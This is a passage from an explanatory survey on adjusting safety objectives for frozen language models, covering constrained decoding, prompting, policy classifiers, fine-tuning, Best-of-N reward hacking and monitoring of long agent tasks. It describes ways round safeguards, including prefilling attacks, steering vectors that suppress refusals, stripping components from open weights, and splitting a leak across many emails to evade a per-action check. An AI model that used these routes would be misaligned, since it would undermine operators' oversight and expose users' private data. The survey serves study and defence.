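*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system of this kind. Agent-C takes a formal specification, the record of earlier calls and the current state of the tools, and tries to generate a call that complies with the specification. If it fails within a set number of attempts, it issues an error call that lists possible reasons. It can also report an error when the model tries to end a session while required calls may still be outstanding.

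Such a guarantee holds only if the specification covers every route to the harm. A ban on deleting files doesn't stop an agent from overwriting one with an empty file. The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of free-text arguments. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but whether the message reveals a customer's medical history again depends on its meaning.

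## How these methods compare with prompting, safety classifiers and fine-tuning

Operators can also change a safety objective by writing it into the prompt, running a separate classifier over the output, or fine-tuning the model. A method that changes decoding is worthwhile only if it adds, removes or reweights objectives better than these alternatives do.

### Prompting

Prompting is the easiest way to add or remove an objective, because it needs no training or access to the model's internals. The operator writes a sentence such as "never reveal an account number" and deletes it when the rule no longer applies. The operator can also write exceptions and combinations that a weighted sum of objectives cannot express.

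Prompting did badly compared with SF-Gen on a 6-billion-parameter model, but in AxBench it beat every steering method on the larger model. In the MATO experiments, most of the improvement came simply from stating the preferences.

Prompting is weakest at reweighting. An operator can write that privacy matters three times as much as politeness, but the sentence has no defined effect on the model's probabilities, so the operator must generate new replies and measure them to find out what it does. Deleting one instruction may also change how the model responds to the others. Instructions also sit in the same text as the user's messages, so a user can try to argue the model out of following them.

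### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional safety classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so adding a category requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, that instead take a developer's written policy as input and reason about whether a text complies with it. They can classify user messages, replies or whole chats. Developers can change the policy at any time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Adding or removing an objective is therefore as easy as with a prompt, but the policy is not part of the frozen model's input.

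Keeping the two apart helps modularity. Suppose the system discards every reply that the classifier flags and lets the frozen model try again. If the classifier checks each rule separately, removing the toxicity rule leaves the rate of detected leaks at zero, whereas with weighted penalties the same change can make leaks more common. (Leaks that the classifier misses could still become more common, if the toxicity rule used to catch them by accident.)

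A safety classifier can reject a reply, but it doesn't help the frozen model write an acceptable one. If the system retries until a reply passes, it needs 1.1 attempts on average when 10% of replies fail, and 10 when 90% fail. Long outputs fail more often. If each paragraph has an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule, only 12% of 20-paragraph reports pass. Checking and rewriting one paragraph at a time takes much less compute, but it distorts the text in the same way as masking. Many systems would refuse instead of retrying. An operator also can't give a yes/no label more weight, though they can make the policy stricter.

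Accuracy is the other concern. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Depending on how the test counts errors, a low score can still mean high accuracy on each policy. If a text counts as correct only when the labels under all the policies are right, 46.3% with five policies and independent errors would mean about 86% accuracy on each. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges that large classifiers trained on labelled data can still do better on some complex risks, and that checking everything may take too much computing time. OpenAI says it has used up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some recent launches.

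### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning builds the mix of objectives into the model's weights, so it adds no computation to each reply. For fixed objectives it often gives the best result, as when Safe RLHF outperformed LARA, but changing the mix usually requires retraining.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes MAH-DPO, a method that gives one model a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. During training, examples about honesty update the honesty head, examples about helpfulness update the helpfulness head, and all of them update the shared layers. At inference time, the operator sets a weight for each head, and the system adds up the heads' token scores using those weights. With two heads, this took 13% longer than with one and used 7% more memory.

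The separate heads matter most when objectives conflict. On data where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagree, ordinary DPO with a single head cut the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07 and helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34. From the same starting scores, MAH-DPO with equal weights raised both slightly, to 0.35 and 0.61. MAH-DPO makes reweighting easy, but adding an objective still requires training, and if that training updates the shared layers, it can change what the older heads do.

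Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for a particular decoding method. In *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the training reward for a response depends on its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, adjusted for how the system will later select responses. This improved win rates by up to 3–8% over other fine-tuning methods when all the models used the same selection procedure. A model trained this way is less suitable for an operator who often changes objectives, because its training assumed a particular reward.

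### Access, cost and guarantees

| Method | Needs from the frozen model | Adding an objective | Reweighting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | text replies | write a sentence | only in words | none |
| Policy-reading classifier | finished replies | write a policy and check every reply | only by rewriting the policy | blocks the violations it detects |
| Best-of-N | N finished replies | find or train a reward model | yes | none in general; a calibrated penalty can hold average measured cost near a limit |
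| Value-guided decoding | token probabilities | fit new weights if the features suffice, otherwise train a value network | in most methods | with exact values, average reward no lower than the frozen model's |
| Activation steering | activations | collect a few hundred examples, then test for side effects | by changing the strength and testing again | none |
| Constrained decoding | token probabilities | write a formal rule | no | no output breaks the rule |
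| Fine-tuning | weights | train again | usually train again | none for a single reply |

Removing an objective is easy with every method except fine-tuning, although the model may no longer meet the other objectives afterwards. Access to the model often determines which methods an operator can use, before cost becomes a factor. An operator who receives only text from a company's server can use only the first three methods.

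### Exploiting an imperfect reward

Best-of-N and value-guided decoding both push the output toward high scores on a reward model, which is only a proxy for what the operator wants. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the system selects for high scores, the more it favours overrated responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

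A small error is enough. Suppose we rank a frozen model's responses by proxy score, and a response's true quality equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. Best-of-N picks a response of rank u with probability density N·u^(N−1), so we can calculate both averages:

| Samples N | Average proxy rank | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
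| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The proxy score keeps improving while the output becomes useless. In a safety setting, the useless 5% might be threats in unusual wording that a classifier rates as perfectly polite.

Real systems show the same rise and fall, usually less sharply. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) both report it on GSM8K. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose and then fell as Best-of-N drew more samples, while the reward kept rising.

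Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although they call the pattern inevitable, the theorem doesn't show that. As a remedy, they score a sample of responses with both the proxy and a more trustworthy judge, then choose the N at which true quality peaks. They can also keep N fixed and pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, and tune the amount of randomness. When they made the proxy wrong about the top 5% of responses, this tuning raised true quality by 10% compared with plain Best-of-N from about 50 samples onward.

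Calibration takes little work if the objectives stay fixed. But each time an operator changes them, the proxy and its errors change too, so the best selection strength may shift. The operator would then need new scores from the trustworthy judge, even if no model needs retraining.

Huang and colleagues instead change the target distribution. In place of the tilted distribution, whose factor grows exponentially with reward, they use

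π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − m)/β),

where m is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This factor grows only linearly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it can make a text at most 11 times as likely as before, while exponential tilting could make it up to about 22,000 times as likely. An overrated text therefore does less damage. For a fixed β, the method's guaranteed performance doesn't get worse with more samples, and its accuracy on GSM8K didn't fall as that of Best-of-N did. The operator still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's unknown error.

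### Correlated proxies and linear rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how much a policy can gain if we know only how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Let κ (kappa) be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy. If the new policy has an average proxy reward of m, its true gain is at least

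κm − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy π departs from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting policy's behaviour.

We can apply this to Best-of-N by treating a whole response as one step and using its rank as the proxy reward. With κ = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.75 standard deviations at N = 5, shrinks to 0.27 at N = 20 and disappears at about N = 29. Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward therefore guarantees no gain under strong selection, although the actual gain may still be large.

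The bound must cover every true reward with that correlation, including very strange ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a linear version, which assumes, as successor features do, that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Training then protects against the worst weights that fit the correlation. These weights also show which features a policy neglects, which could help an operator correct the proxy.

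The linear version did best in its own worst case but lost its advantage when the evaluation used features missing from training. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy measured vehicle speed while the true reward depended on commuting time. The linear reward assumption can therefore protect against wrong weights, but much less against a missing feature. Liu and colleagues trained new policies instead of changing decoding, and they left the linear version out of their language-model experiment because the rewards there had only one feature.

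### Text that the frozen model rarely writes

Decoding can only promote text that the frozen model already gives some probability. Even a perfect reward model can't select a response that never appears among the candidates. If the frozen model writes a suitable response with probability 0.001, the chance of getting at least one in 100 samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples.

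Value-guided decoding can do better in principle, because it raises the probability of a rare response token by token. Raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 50% requires multiplying its odds by 999, which takes a reward advantage of 6.9β over the alternatives. But the value network has to assign high values to the partial responses that lead to that response, and 1,000 training texts from the frozen model would contain about one example of it.

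Rare responses also make reward errors more dangerous. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging π*(y)/π₀(y) over texts from the policy π* that the operator would like to match. A large average means poor coverage. If π* always gives one response that the frozen model writes with probability p, the average is 1/p, or 1,000 in this example. For a reward model with a root-mean-square error of ε, they prove that in the worst case every method falls short of π* by at least

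¼ · √(coverage) · ε.

With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.08 when rewards range from 0 to 1. As with errors in a linear reward, the average error can be small even if the error on a rare text is large, here up to 0.32.

In safety problems, the refusal may be the rare text. Lin and Zhang tested this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

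| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0 | 67.8 |
| Best of 64 | 34.3 | 65.9 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 59.4 |

Best-of-64 hardly helped the smaller model, possibly in part because its reward model was weaker. Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token to insert when the frozen model is uncertain about the next one, so it can start a continuation that the frozen model would rarely choose. On the larger model, the attack success rate was 26% with the gradient and 38% without it. GGRO eases the coverage problem, but the frozen model still generates most of the text after the inserted token.

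Fine-tuning on written examples can teach a model responses that it would otherwise almost never give. Reinforcement learning has more trouble with this because it usually learns from the model's own samples, which rarely include such responses.

Attackers can also benefit from sampling many replies. If a safety component cuts the probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 0.1%, someone who can try 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one. *InfAlign* includes this case by training models against an attacker who keeps the worst of N replies.

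### Verifiable and subjective objectives

Shen and colleagues conclude that objectives a program can check gain most from guided decoding, while subjective ones gain most from training. In their guided decoding, the frozen model proposes several candidates for each step and a reward model picks one. The table shows scores before and after each method. The fine-tuned model weighted its heads equally, while guided decoding targeted one objective at a time.

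| Objective | Fine-tuning (MAH-DPO) | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 0.711 → 0.725 | 0.685 → 0.799 |
| Engagement in mathematics | 0.501 → 0.873 | 0.513 → 0.719 |
| Helpfulness | 0.580 → 0.639 | 0.575 → 0.671 |
| Honesty | 0.304 → 0.369 | 0.304 → 0.469 |
| Truthfulness | 0.189 → 0.248 | 0.190 → 0.330 |
| Engagement in tutoring | 0.322 → 0.451 | 0.338 → 0.466 |

Only the mathematics results fit the conclusion. Helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness improved more with guided decoding, and engagement in tutoring improved about equally with both methods. For the three human values, trained reward models both guided the decoding and scored the outputs, so some of guided decoding's gains may come from fitting the reward models rather than from better responses. Aiming at one objective at a time also gave guided decoding an advantage.

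The conclusion is still plausible in theory, because a program that checks answers reliably has few errors for strong selection to exploit. Among safety rules, a ban on phone numbers can be checked almost this reliably, but a ban on threats depends on a fallible judge. The two approaches can also be combined. Guiding the fine-tuned model for honesty raised its score to 0.520, higher than either method alone. But guided decoding is slow, taking about four times as long as random sampling on a sample of mathematics problems.

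### Who can remove an objective

A separate safety component lets operators correct mistakes quickly. If a new rule on medical advice blocks questions about first aid, a hospital can remove the rule the same day without changing the frozen model. With fine-tuning, the developer would have to retrain the model or return to an older version, which might also undo unrelated improvements.

The same property makes safety depend on whoever runs the model. When a company hosts the model, users can't access the component, and the company can restrict which staff may change its settings. If the weights are public, anyone can run the frozen model without the component, which leaves no protection if the model has no safety training of its own. They can also reverse the component's effect with negative weights, as the MOD experiments showed.

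Fine-tuned safety is harder to remove but not permanent. Kang and colleagues suppressed refusals in safety-trained models by adding a steering vector. An operator could reduce the risk by using fine-tuning for rules that should always hold and a separate component for rules that vary between users. Even then, testing one configuration gives little evidence about the others, because SF-Gen's results show that removing one objective can weaken control over the rest. Seven objectives that an operator can switch on and off give 128 combinations.

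### Frontier models and long tasks

Most experiments on these decoding and steering methods used frozen models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest had about 70 billion. Companies rarely give outsiders the activations or full token probabilities of their most capable models, so independent researchers can't test most of these methods on them. These models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which makes the final reply even harder to predict.

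There is even less evidence on long agent tasks. Shen and colleagues' tutoring dialogues averaged eight turns, and they evaluated the tutor by simulating only the student's next turn. An agent may take hundreds of actions, and harm can come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, an agent could send a customer's medical history to a stranger in ten emails that each reveal little, and a component that scores each email separately would miss this. Even a check that fails only once in 1,000 actions has a 39% chance of failing at least once in a 500-action task.
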